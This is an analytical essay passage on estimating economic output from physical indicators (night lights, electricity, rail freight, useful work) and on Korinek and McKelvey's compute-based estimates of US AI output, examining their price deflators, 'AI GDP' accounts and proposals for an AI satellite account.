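Many poor countries lack good electricity data as well as good GDP data. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) instead uses satellite measurements of light at night, which cover almost all of the world's population. US Air Force weather satellites photograph the whole planet every evening, and a public archive going back to 1992 rates the brightness of each square kilometer or so on a scale from 0 to 63.

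"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" compared the brightness of night lights with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Its regression removed each country's average and each year's average to test whether a country's GDP was unusually high in years when its lights were unusually bright. A 1 percent increase in lights went with an increase in GDP of about 0.28 percent. Electricity consumption gave almost the same coefficient in the 128 countries that had the data, and using both together improved the prediction only modestly. Drops in brightness predicted lost output as reliably as gains predicted growth, so lights can register a recession. But they are a noisy measure, accounting for about 21 percent of the variation in GDP that remained after the country and year averages were removed.

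Noise also explains why the coefficient is far below one. Henderson and colleagues estimate that true GDP growth of 1 percent raises lights by slightly more than 1 percent. But lights also change for reasons unrelated to the economy, so a 1 percent increase in lights predicts only about 0.3 percent more GDP.

They then combined the two imperfect sources:

best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

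The weight λ depends on how good the official statistics are, and is about one half for countries with the weakest statistics. If such a country reports growth of 3 percent and its lights grow 20 percent, which predicts growth of 6 percent, the best estimate is 4.5 percent. For some countries the combined estimate differed from the official figure by as much as 3 percentage points a year.

Some places have to be left out of night-light comparisons. Nearly all the light from Equatorial Guinea comes from oil producers burning off gas, and much of Singapore already has the maximum brightness reading of 63, so growth in those areas can't raise it.

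Night lights are especially useful for detecting governments that exaggerate growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared lights with reported GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and found that the same increase in lights went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Magee and Doces, in an earlier study of night lights, *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, estimated the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

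Martinez found that differences in economic structure and income didn't account for the gap, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that autocracies grow through activities that emit little light. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate growth or faced fewer checks, which is hard to explain unless somebody is altering the numbers.

### The Li Keqiang index

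In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made". He said he watched electricity, rail freight and bank loans instead. WikiLeaks published a cable describing the conversation, and in 2010 *The Economist* turned the three series into an index.

By then economists had been arguing about Chinese growth for years. Thomas Rawski suggested in 2001 that the economy might have grown 2 percent a year or less between 1997 and 2001, against an official 7.1 percent, and others raised similar doubts after comparing GDP with the country's use of energy, steel and cement. *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel, 2013) estimated how GDP had moved with Li's indicators from 2000 to 2009, then used that relationship to predict growth through 2012. The predictions were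 close to the official figures, as were predictions based on trading partners' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials couldn't have altered.

In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) used night lights to estimate how much weight each of Li's three indicators deserved. They reasoned that errors in satellite images are unrelated to errors in Chinese statistics. Using data for 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013, they gave loans well over half the weight and rail freight very little. *How to measure China's true economic growth*, published in *The Economist* in 2023, rounds the weights to 60 percent for loans, 30 for electricity and 10 for rail.

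The index can change greatly with its weights. Suppose loans grow 14 percent, electricity is flat and rail freight falls 10 percent. Equal weights give growth of 1.3 percent, which would suggest a crisis, while weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent give 7.4 percent. Something like this happened in late 2015, when freight and electricity were weak and the financial press was predicting a "hard landing". Clark and colleagues concluded that growth was close to the official rate and perhaps a little higher.

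Neither test can show that the official level of growth is right. Fernald and colleagues pointed out that if China had always overstated its growth, their statistical relationship would contain the same bias. Clark and colleagues scaled their index to official growth up to 2012, so their test has the same problem. The two studies support only the narrower conclusion that the official figures didn't miss a sudden collapse in 2012 or 2015.

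Rail freight was a poor guide to economic output because the economy had come to rely less on it. *What to Trust?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2016) reports that more than half of rail freight was coal, so a slowdown in rail mostly reflected the slowdown in power generation. Roads carried about 79 percent of all freight, and parcel deliveries grew 48 percent in a year.

### Power grids in the 2020 lockdowns

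Electricity use was best suited to tracking economic output in the spring of 2020, when output changed enormously within weeks, before technology or prices could, and governments needed to know the damage at once. *Early Economic Impacts of COVID-19 in Europe* (Cicala, 2020) uses hourly data from 2016 onward to estimate each European country's normal electricity consumption, given the hour, day of the week, time of year, holidays and temperature. These factors usually explain more than 90 percent of the variation, so most of what remained was likely to be the effect of the pandemic.

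In the week ending April 4, electricity consumption across Europe was about 10 percent below normal. It was down 23 percent in Italy and 15 percent in Spain, but up 3 percent in Sweden, which had no general lockdown. Cicala's paper is dated April 8, and Eurostat published its first estimate of GDP for that quarter on July 31.

Cicala took the ratio of electricity use to output from the 2008 recession, when US GDP fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough and weather-adjusted electricity use fell about 5 percent. He noted that lockdowns might differ because people working from home could produce as much with less power. *Tracking GDP in real-time using electricity market data*, by Carlo Fezzi and Valeria Fanghella (2020), later tested the method by estimating GDP losses for twelve European countries. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with official figures for the first half of that year.

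That result applies to large, sudden shocks. Cicala expected electricity to become less useful as an indicator over longer periods, as prices and technology change. Even a sudden shock can make an indicator misleading if it mostly hits sectors the indicator doesn't track well. *The Economist* argued that the pandemic made the Li Keqiang index unreliable because retail sales, air travel and property fell much further than industry, electricity or rail freight. The falling energy intensity of China's economy, which critics usually blamed, had been less of a problem, because economists can subtract a steady trend in intensity and learn from the deviations.

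### Useful work and the unexplained part of growth

Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr, at the business school INSEAD, made a stronger claim, which is that energy helps to cause growth. The usual way to explain growth is to add up the contributions of capital and labor:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labor's share × growth in labor) + residual

Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that the residual, which is growth in total factor productivity, accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Most economists attribute the residual to technical progress.

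Ayres and Warr tried adding energy as a third input. They measured it as exergy, the part of energy that can do work, which excludes things like lukewarm water. Raw exergy wasn't enough to explain American growth since 1900. Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for Growth*, found that useful work was. Useful work is what remains after conversion losses, such as the turning of a wheel or the heat inside a furnace:

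useful work = primary energy × average conversion efficiency

If a country burns 100 units of coal at 5 percent efficiency, it gets 5 units of useful work. If it later burns 200 units at 20 percent, it gets 40. Fuel use has doubled, but useful work has risen eightfold, which is much closer to how output grew in the twentieth century. A growth model that includes useful work as an input alongside capital and labor reproduces US growth from 1900 to 1973–74 with little need for a separate residual.

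However, conversion efficiency itself reflects technical progress. Better turbines and motors raise it, so the model has partly moved the residual into the useful work series. This is still informative, because it ties a vague idea of progress to something engineers can measure. But it doesn't show that energy caused the growth, rather than the inventions that made energy more useful.

Economists also object that energy's share of costs is too small for it to explain the residual. In a competitive economy, a firm buys an input until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs, so an input's share of costs should equal its proportional effect on output. If energy is 5 percent of costs, using 10 percent more energy should raise output by only about 0.5 percent. In 2013 Ayres, Jeroen van den Bergh and colleagues replied that this theorem assumes firms can freely substitute one input for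 another. In their paper's abstract, which the P2P Foundation reproduces, they argue that physical constraints on substitution make energy much more important than its cost share suggests.

A factory can't replace its electricity with more workers, and a blackout costs far more than the unsold power. Losing energy would therefore be a disaster, as losing water would be, but growth depends on what additional energy adds. A firm that could gain a lot from extra electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would presumably have bought it already.

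Causation can also run from economic growth to energy use, because people with higher incomes buy more cars and heat bigger houses. Ayres, Ayres and Warr (2003), in *Exergy, power and work in the US economy, 1900–1998*, describe a loop in which cheaper energy lowers prices, lower prices increase demand, and larger production makes energy cheaper again. A hundred or more studies have tried to separate the two directions by testing whether changes in energy use help predict later changes in GDP, or the reverse. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed this literature in 2014 and found no genuine effect overall. The one robust result was that output drives energy use once researchers control for energy prices.

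Falling power use is a sign of falling output whichever one causes the other. The direction of causation matters a great deal, though, to a government that hopes to create growth by building power stations.

A good indicator of output needs a lasting relationship with output, and the relationship between useful work and GDP seems to have changed in the 1970s. *Energy Use and Economic Development*, which covers several countries, reports that the useful work behind each unit of GDP rose for decades and then began to fall around the first oil crisis. Warr and Ayres (2012), in *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth*, added information to their model as another source of growth. Both papers suggest that useful work is a good guide to an economy of steel, railways and cars, and a weaker one to an economy of software. The years before 1973 were also an easy test of the indicator,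 because useful work and output both rose strongly.

### Energy intensity and GDP per kilowatt-hour

Energy intensity, the total energy an economy uses per dollar of real GDP, has fallen in rich countries for at least forty years because machines waste less energy, services have grown faster than heavy industry, and these countries now import some of the steel and cement they use. Growth in energy use therefore understates economic growth, and the gap is larger when intensity falls faster.

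In *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025) propose tracking GDP per kilowatt-hour as AI spreads. They call this measure the "Economic Productivity of Energy". It is the inverse of energy intensity, so it contains the same information, but they prefer it because it shows how much an economy can produce from a limited supply of energy. They want governments to publish it at least quarterly, with separate figures for different sectors.

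They base their warning on early industrial England. Using Paolo Malanima's historical data, they report that England and Wales produced about $0.21 of GDP per kilowatt-hour before industrialization. The figure fell to $0.11 as coal and steam spread, then recovered only to about $0.13. They attribute the fall to steam being a "pre-scientific" technology, which people adopted for profit before anyone understood how to make it efficient. The ratio didn't collapse with electricity and microelectronics, which came after the relevant science. They think AI resembles steam in this respect.

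The fall in GDP per kilowatt-hour is plausible, since England burned enormous amounts of coal, but the explanation that people didn't understand thermodynamics is much weaker. Steam engines became more efficient throughout the period, and James Watt's used far less coal than Thomas Newcomen's for the same work. GDP per kilowatt-hour fell anyway because people used so many more engines, and because they also burned coal to make products such as iron and bricks and to heat their homes. Coal had been replacing wood in English homes and workshops well before steam engines were common. So cheap coal and a new mix of industries probably lowered the ratio more than ignorance of thermodynamics did.

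The pattern of "shock, decline, recovery" also rests on a single case. Italy industrialized later and had no such fall, the next two industrial revolutions didn't cause one, and England's recovery was slight. Data from one country aren't enough to separate the effect of a lack of scientific knowledge from the effect of plentiful local coal.

A fall in the ratio is not necessarily bad news either. The English grew richer while the ratio halved, and some of the poorest countries in the world have the highest ratios today. Contucci and colleagues attribute the high ratios partly to the human effort that energy statistics leave out. Adding 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day for each person's food lowers the ratios of poor countries considerably but barely changes those of rich ones. Weber's objection about the power loom applies here too.

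AI would be slow to show up in the ratio in any case. The chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count need slightly more than 10 gigawatts, or about 90 terawatt-hours a year at full load. That is around 0.1 percent of the world's roughly 170,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy use, after allowing for losses at power stations. If AI's power use tripled and the increase added nothing to GDP, world GDP per kilowatt-hour would be about a quarter of a percent lower. The ratio normally improves by 1 to 2 percent a year, so a cold winter could hide this effect. Separate figures for data centers would be much more informative than the world ratio.

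### When the link breaks, and whether data centers break it

A physical indicator fails when efficiency changes unpredictably. China's energy intensity declined steadily, which did little harm to the indicator, but the upheaval in Ukraine made any constant elasticity a guess. Data centers resemble Ukraine more than China. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task falls at least tenfold a year, a decline so steep that a modest error in the estimate makes power use a poor guide to output. If a company's power use doubles while its energy per task falls tenfold, it is doing twenty times as much work, but if energy per task falls only fivefold, it is doing ten times as much.

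Changes in what energy is used for distort the estimates just as much, and data centers resemble the nuclear plants that the Fed had to exclude. Suppose data centers use 5 percent of a country's electricity and produce 0.5 percent of its GDP. If their electricity use and output both grow 20 percent while the rest of the economy stands still, total electricity use rises 1 percent and GDP rises 0.1 percent. An economist who assumed an elasticity of one would overstate growth tenfold. In Ireland, data centers' share of metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024, so anyone using Irish electricity data to track the wider economy now has to exclude data centers first.

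A data center's electricity meter gives one reading for all the work done inside, including a training run, a company's email and a chatbot's replies to customers in another country, although GDP treats each of these differently.

Data centers are easier to meter, at least in principle, because they use a lot of power and utilities record it precisely. But grid data like Cicala's miss electricity that a plant generates for itself, and some AI data centers, including xAI's in Memphis, have run partly on their own gas turbines. Private companies hold much of the detailed data, and the Fed's experience suggests that they won't keep supplying it unless the law requires them to. If the readings are complete, they can show fairly well whether a site is running at full load, half empty or shutting down, because the equipment inside a building changes less in a month than the industry does in a year.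 Electricity data had the same advantage during the 2020 lockdowns.

An indicator loses its value when people have a reason to manipulate it. Li's three series were useful partly because officials' careers depended on GDP instead. China set a target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by about 20 percent between 2006 and 2010. As the deadline approached, local officials met their quotas by cutting off power to factories, many of which then bought diesel generators that were dirtier and less efficient.

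Contucci and colleagues suggest granting subsidies or permits only when GDP per kilowatt-hour stays stable or improves, which would carry a similar risk. A country could pass that test by moving its data centers abroad and importing the same AI services. It would lose a little value added but use a lot less electricity, so its ratio would rise without anyone saving energy.

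## Estimating AI output from compute

A data center's electricity use indicates how many chips are running, though not what their work is worth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate US AI output from 2023 to 2025 by converting electricity into chip-hours, chip-hours into dollars using chip rental prices, and dollars into output of constant quality. They estimate that in both 2024 and 2025, spending on AI compute grew more than 140 percent, computing capacity more than 200 percent, and quality-adjusted output more than 2,000 percent.

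McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek wrote the paper as a professor at the University of Virginia and a fellow of the Peterson Institute. He also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and would look more important if the high figures were right. The paper states its assumptions clearly enough that anyone can change them and see how the results change.

### From electricity to chip-hours

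The estimate begins with projections, published by SemiAnalysis in 2024, of the electricity that AI data centers would use. Korinek and McKelvey divide this energy among types of chip, using data on how many of each type companies have installed and how much power each one draws. Epoch AI uses a formula for its own data on chip clusters that shows how power and chips are connected:

power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

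System overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and network switches, and Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.82 for it. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total electricity use divided by its computing equipment's use, so it includes cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With that overhead and a PUE of 1.2, each one needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so a million kilowatt-hours would run H100s for about 650,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $1.3 million of compute from perhaps $85,000 of electricity.

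The same data give physical output in H100-equivalents. This unit understates how much better chips have become at running AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. They found that the two estimates agree once they allow for the difference in geography. The growth rates differ more. Worldwide spending rose 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent in the US.

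The American total also looks high beside Epoch AI's published count. World capacity tripled in 2025 to 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of the year, so it averaged about 9 million, while the power-based estimate for the US alone is 10.7 million. Different ways of converting chips, or older chips that Epoch AI leaves out, may explain part of the gap. But the electricity figures could also be too high, because they are forecasts, not meter readings. If the forecasts are too high by the same proportion every year, the dollar totals are too large but the growth rates are still right.

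### From chip-hours to dollars

Most AI chips belong to the companies that use them, so nobody pays rent on them. Korinek and McKelvey multiply all chip-hours by a market rental price anyway, much as national accountants add to GDP the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. The last column of this table shows their spending estimates divided by their capacity estimates.

| Year | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Spending on compute | Spending per H100-equivalent |
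|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.09 million | $37 billion | $33,900 |
| 2024 | 3.41 million | $90 billion | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 10.7 million | $219 billion | $20,500 |

The cost of a unit of compute falls by 22 or 23 percent a year. The method holds the rental price of each type of chip constant at its lowest contract rate, so the entire decline comes from companies switching to newer chips that do more per dollar.

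Actual rental prices change a lot. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Since October was a low, prices had probably been falling during at least part of the period the estimate covers, and true spending would then have grown more slowly than the table shows. The later rise has the opposite effect, because the same chips running for the same hours would have produced compute worth 38 percent more by March, while a method with fixed rental prices would show no change.

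Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed firms and found that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. It scales the 2026 figure up to about $280 billion for all private employers, and the same scaling gives about $184 billion for 2025. That is similar in size to the compute estimate of $219 billion, but it is only weak support, because the compute estimate also includes chips that AI companies use to train models and serve free users, while the survey covers only what firms spend on AI.

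### From dollars to quality-adjusted output

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all compute goes to inference and half to training and other research, and they apply a separate deflator to each half.

The inference deflator uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) groups these models into tiers by benchmark scores and records the lowest price in each tier. The price of matching GPT-4's performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Korinek and McKelvey combine the tiers into a monthly chained Fisher index and find that the price of a token of given quality falls about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of that quality as it did a year before.

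Newer models also write longer answers. Their responses to benchmark questions have been growing about 2.2 times a year, so a buyer needs more tokens to get the same question answered. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves an annual gain of about 16 times, or a 94 percent fall in price. The growth of inference output in 2024 is then:

growth in spending × fall in price = 2.45 × 15.9 = 39 times

The index adds a new top tier only in the month after that tier appears, so it never counts the benefit of being able to buy a capability that no earlier model had. Korinek and McKelvey mention an earlier case of this kind of omission. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1999 that the US price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include cell phones.

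Training has no comparable price, since companies rarely sell a training run. For this half, Korinek and McKelvey rely on Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The requirement halves about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Korinek and McKelvey's published growth rates match this gain multiplied by growth in physical compute, not by growth in spending:

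growth in physical compute × algorithmic progress = 3.12 × 2.83 = 8.8 times

The two calculations start from different quantities because token prices already reflect cheaper chips, while the estimate of algorithmic progress does not. Multiplying physical compute by the fall in token prices would count improvements in chips twice.

Korinek and McKelvey combine the halves by weighting each growth factor by its share of spending. With an even split, the result is the average of 39 and 8.8, or 23.9, which gives the published growth of 2,290 percent for 2024. This is a Laspeyres calculation. A Fisher index would give 18.5, the geometric mean of the two factors, and growth of about 1,750 percent, more than 500 percentage points lower.

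### What buyers paid for better models

Dividing total spending by the 94 percent deflator assumes that every buyer could use the cheapest model in each tier and considered it as good as the others. Demirer and colleagues found that most buyers chose other models. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, yet they processed less than a third of the tokens for most of 2025. Firms may have paid more for reliability, privacy or support, or because the benchmarks miss real differences in ability.

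The average price that buyers paid was fairly flat during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens for prompts and $2 to $4 for answers, but they chose better models. The model behind the median token scored 30 points out of 100 in January and 44 in December. In the December data, each extra point went with a price about 3.9 percent higher, so 14 points were worth roughly 70 percent more. Getting tokens worth 70 percent more for the same money is equivalent to a price fall of about 40 percent, far less than 94 percent. This estimate is crude because it applies one month's prices to a whole year.

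A more careful study, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), reached a similar number by combining 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. Its matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model, fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies rarely cut the price of a model once it was on sale. Instead, they released a better one at about the same price. Its hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell about 40 percent a year. The decline came in steps, and half of it came in the two months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

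The 40 percent estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent, and it weights every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found a steeper fall of about 86 percent, or 95 percent after weighting by tokens. The weighted figure is close to the one Korinek and McKelvey use, but it covers a single marketplace for one year.

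Other estimates track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that this price falls by a factor of five to ten a year. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated a factor of 13. Such estimates show how fast a capability becomes affordable, which matters to someone deciding when to automate a task. They are less suited to deflating total AI spending, because most of that money goes to other models.

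### How far the headline moves

The next table recalculates growth in AI output for 2025 using Korinek and McKelvey's averaging method. It keeps their figures for growth in spending (2.42 times) and training output (8.9 times), but varies the price decline and the share of compute used for inference.

| Source of price index | Annual price fall | Growth if inference is 25% | Growth if inference is 50% | Growth if inference is 75% |
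|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 1,530% | 2,270% | 3,010% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast estimate | 90% | 1,170% | 1,560% | 1,940% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow estimate | 80% | 870% | 950% | 1,030% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | 40% | 670% | 550% | 420% |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 630% | 470% | 320% |

The growth estimate depends most on the deflator. With an even split between training and inference, replacing the 94 percent price decline with Zhu's 40 percent reduces growth from 2,270 to 550 percent. The split has a larger effect when inference prices fall quickly. With the slower deflators, the effect also reverses direction, because training then grows faster than inference.

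The estimate also depends on whether inference's share of compute changed. If it rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in 2025, spending on inference would have grown by a factor of 3.6 instead of 2.4, and inference output by a factor of 58 instead of 39. Only the companies know whether such a shift happened.

The training deflator is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent interval for the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would put the headline figure between about 2,110 and 2,820 percent. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, but Korinek and McKelvey apply it to all research compute, including experiments, later stages of training and the production of synthetic data. The deflator also measures effective compute, and nobody has shown that tripling the effective compute used in training triples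 a model's value.

Every figure in the table is still far above the 142 percent growth in spending. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would be extraordinary even if they had overstated their quality adjustment "somewhat". The table supports that claim, but it doesn't justify quoting 2,000 percent as a measurement.

### AI GDP as an island

Korinek and McKelvey estimate what they call AI GDP. They imagine moving every data center and AI laboratory to an island with no people that must import its labor and electricity. The island sells inference to the human economy and invests in new models. Its GDP is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it imports.

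| Item, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training compute (investment in models) | +109.6 |
| AI services sold to the human economy | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Chips cancel out in the island's accounts because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports, just as servers from Taiwan are in the US accounts. The island's accounts differ from the ordinary ones mainly in how they treat inference. In the five-firm economy, the law firm's $90 research service is counted only as part of the price of legal work. The island counts it as an export, and therefore as final output.

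About $250 billion is close to the revenue of American passenger airlines and about 0.8 percent of US GDP. The official accounts already include much of it under headings such as software, cloud computing and research, so it isn't an addition to GDP.

Korinek and McKelvey have little information on AI companies' profit margins, so they assume that revenue from services is 1.5 times the cost of inference compute. With a ratio of 1, AI GDP would be $196 billion, and with a ratio of 2 it would be $306 billion. One check on this assumption is Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which shows revenue of $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure spending of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was 1.8 times that expense, and the ratio to inference alone must be higher if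 the expense includes any training. But Anthropic sells mostly to paying businesses in a year of scarce computing power, so it probably earns more per chip than the industry did in 2025.

The $164 billion in services is also more than double the $72 billion that Bontadini and colleagues estimated for worldwide revenue from AI software and services in the same year. The difference is partly deliberate, because the method values compute rather than sales and so includes free chatbots and the AI that companies run inside their own products. Korinek and McKelvey see this as an advantage over revenue data. But the method values free use at the cost of providing it, which may be much more or much less than its worth to the user.

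Like GDP, AI GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. This matters more for AI than for most industries because chips become obsolete within a few years, and replacing them takes much of the rental income. If depreciation were half of the $219 billion, the island's net income would be about $140 billion.

### The $31 trillion AI economy

The estimate of real AI GDP is the hardest to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey set their index at 100 in 2023, and it reaches 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025. Scaling 2023 AI GDP of $42 billion by this index gives $31.2 trillion for 2025 in 2023 dollars, compared with roughly $29 trillion for official US GDP. By this measure, AI produced more than the entire US economy in 2025, even though it received less than 1% of the country's spending.

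The arithmetic is correct, but it answers a question that nobody should ask about a good whose price has collapsed, which is what the output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. At those prices, buyers would have needed more than the whole national income to pay for it, so they would have bought a tiny fraction. The same index can be scaled to the prices of 2025 instead:

| AI GDP | 2023 | 2025 |
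|---|---|---|
| At each year's own prices | $42 billion | $251 billion |
| In 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $31,200 billion |
| In 2025 dollars | $0.3 billion | $251 billion |

The last two rows both show 744-fold growth, and the choice of base year only determines which year's figure is absurd. AI output grows larger than the US economy in 2023 dollars, while in 2025 dollars the American AI industry of 2023 produced about as much as a few large supermarkets sell in a year.

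The same problem arises in the economy of haircuts and AI-written reports. In year 4, people bought 100,000 reports for a total of ten cents. At the year 1 price, those reports would be worth $100,000, over a hundred times the $900 spent on haircuts. This is why BEA recommends comparing sectors in current dollars.

The index is more useful for tracking change. It shows that the AI sector's capacity is growing very quickly, which a finance ministry that looked only at revenue could miss. But measured growth still depends on the deflator, and switching from one price index to another would cut it by three-quarters even if nothing changed in the data centers.

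Korinek and McKelvey compare the island to a country whose exports keep getting cheaper. Its terms of trade, the price of what it sells relative to what it buys, get worse almost as fast as its output grows. In 2024 the island sold 39 times as much inference as the year before and earned 2.4 times as much for it. In 1958 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed that in extreme cases a country can become poorer by producing more, which he called immiserizing growth. AI companies' revenue is rising quickly, so they are not at that point, but most of the gain from cheaper tokens has gone to their customers.

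### Margins, benchmarks and diminishing value

Unobserved margins affect growth as well as the level of AI GDP, because the method takes spending from the cost side and prices from the sales side. The correct formula has a third term:

growth in output = growth in cost × fall in price × change in markup

The markup is revenue divided by cost. Korinek and McKelvey leave the markup term out, which doesn't affect their estimate if markups are steady. Suppose that competition cut the markup from 2 to 1.5 in a year. That alone would have lowered the price by a quarter without any improvement in technology, and inference output would have grown 29-fold instead of 39-fold. They reply that estimates by Epoch AI show modest, positive margins, which is consistent with stable margins. But it is also consistent with large swings between model releases, so the estimates make a big error less likely without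 ruling it out.

Benchmarks pose a deeper problem. Demirer and colleagues warn that moving from 20 to 21 on their index need not be worth as much as moving from 60 to 61. In six of the nine benchmarks he could check, Zhu found signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but cut the estimated annual price decline from 59 to 32 percent under one of his methods. A set of benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly and still fail to measure how much better one is than another, which a price index requires.

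Even a perfect benchmark would measure a model's ability, not its usefulness. The economist Timothy Taylor argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that more speed and power may have considerable value up to a point and much less beyond it, so a 2,000 percent rise in output doesn't mean a 2,000 percent rise in value to users. A translator who already gets a correct translation gains nothing from a model that could also solve Olympiad problems.

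Market data support this. Demirer and colleagues found that nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or lower when the best scored above 70. Programmers chose much stronger models than people who wanted translation or trivia. Translators paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens, while firms working on search engine optimization paid $1.40.

Chaining partly accounts for diminishing value, since it gives less weight to tokens as they become cheaper. But the index's accuracy depends on its tiers. If a user upgrades to a model with twice the score and uses it for the same work, the index shows a large increase in output, even though the user may notice no difference. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. They describe their figures as potential for economic impact, not impact itself, which makes the figures much easier to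 defend.

### Full pass-through as an upper bound

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the improvement in AI had passed into final output. They call this an upper bound because nobody knows how firms turn inference into final goods.

The law firm shows why the true figure is probably much lower. If its $90 research service becomes sixteen times better over a year at the same price, full pass-through would require a corresponding gain in the legal work clients receive. But lawyers still have to meet clients, negotiate and wait for court dates, so they may finish a few more cases, or do the same cases with somewhat better research. The accounts will record the extra cases but may miss the better research.

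The bound also depends on how growth is calculated. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.35 percent in 2024. Weighted by the 2023 share, AI output growth of 2,600 percent would add 3.9 percentage points to GDP growth in 2024. An annual Fisher calculation, which also uses the 2024 share, gives about 2 points. Monthly chaining, which values each month's extra output at nearly current prices, gives about 0.8 points for 2024 and 1.8 for 2025. Even complete pass-through could therefore have added less than half of the published bound.

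Korinek and McKelvey agree that mismeasurement of AI is not yet large enough to change headline GDP much, though they are concerned about the future. Better semiconductors and free websites made people more productive, but people still had to do the work, which limited how much output GDP could leave out. If AI can replace workers, its price may start to follow wages rather than the price of last year's AI. AI prices would then fall more slowly, or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would appear in GDP directly and perhaps abruptly.

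The flat index that Zhu found for early 2026 and the jump in chip rents both fit this prediction. They fit a chip shortage just as well, and SemiAnalysis describes one, with every type of chip sold out for on-demand rental. A shortage would ease as new data centers opened, but a link between token prices and wages would last. Prices in 2027 and 2028 should show which explanation is better. Until then, the argument rests on how many jobs AI can do without human help, which no price index measures.

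### An AI satellite account

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of spending, physical capacity and quality-adjusted output could become part of an AI satellite account. Highfill and colleagues point out that officials would first have to decide what counts as AI production, including whether data center construction does.

Government data would help only a little in separating AI from the rest of each product category. The National Science Foundation first asked companies about AI research in its 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported some, but it hasn't asked consistently since. Wage and job data cover data scientists and software testers, but much of their work isn't AI. Highfill and colleagues expect to need outside data because they think new official surveys would take many years.

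Compute estimates would be useful in a satellite account for AI because they are quick to produce and don't depend on companies labeling their sales as AI. BEA's standard satellite accounts cover only production already in GDP, but the compute method also counts free use. Free use would need a separate line to keep AI's share of GDP meaningful.

Prices are the hardest part of this estimate. Highfill and colleagues say that the choice of price index could substantially affect measured growth, especially for chips and servers. Publishing a single real growth rate would require choosing among deflators that put growth in 2025 anywhere from about 300 to 3,000 percent. BEA could publish spending and physical capacity as ordinary statistics and label quality-adjusted output as experimental, showing results under several price indexes.

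The most useful new data could come from a short, confidential survey asking the largest owners of AI chips how many chip-hours they used, what share went to training, and what they charged outside customers. The answers would replace the projected electricity use, the fixed rental prices and the assumed even split with observations. They would not measure how much better this year's tokens are than last year's.

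## Tokens and joules as units of AI output

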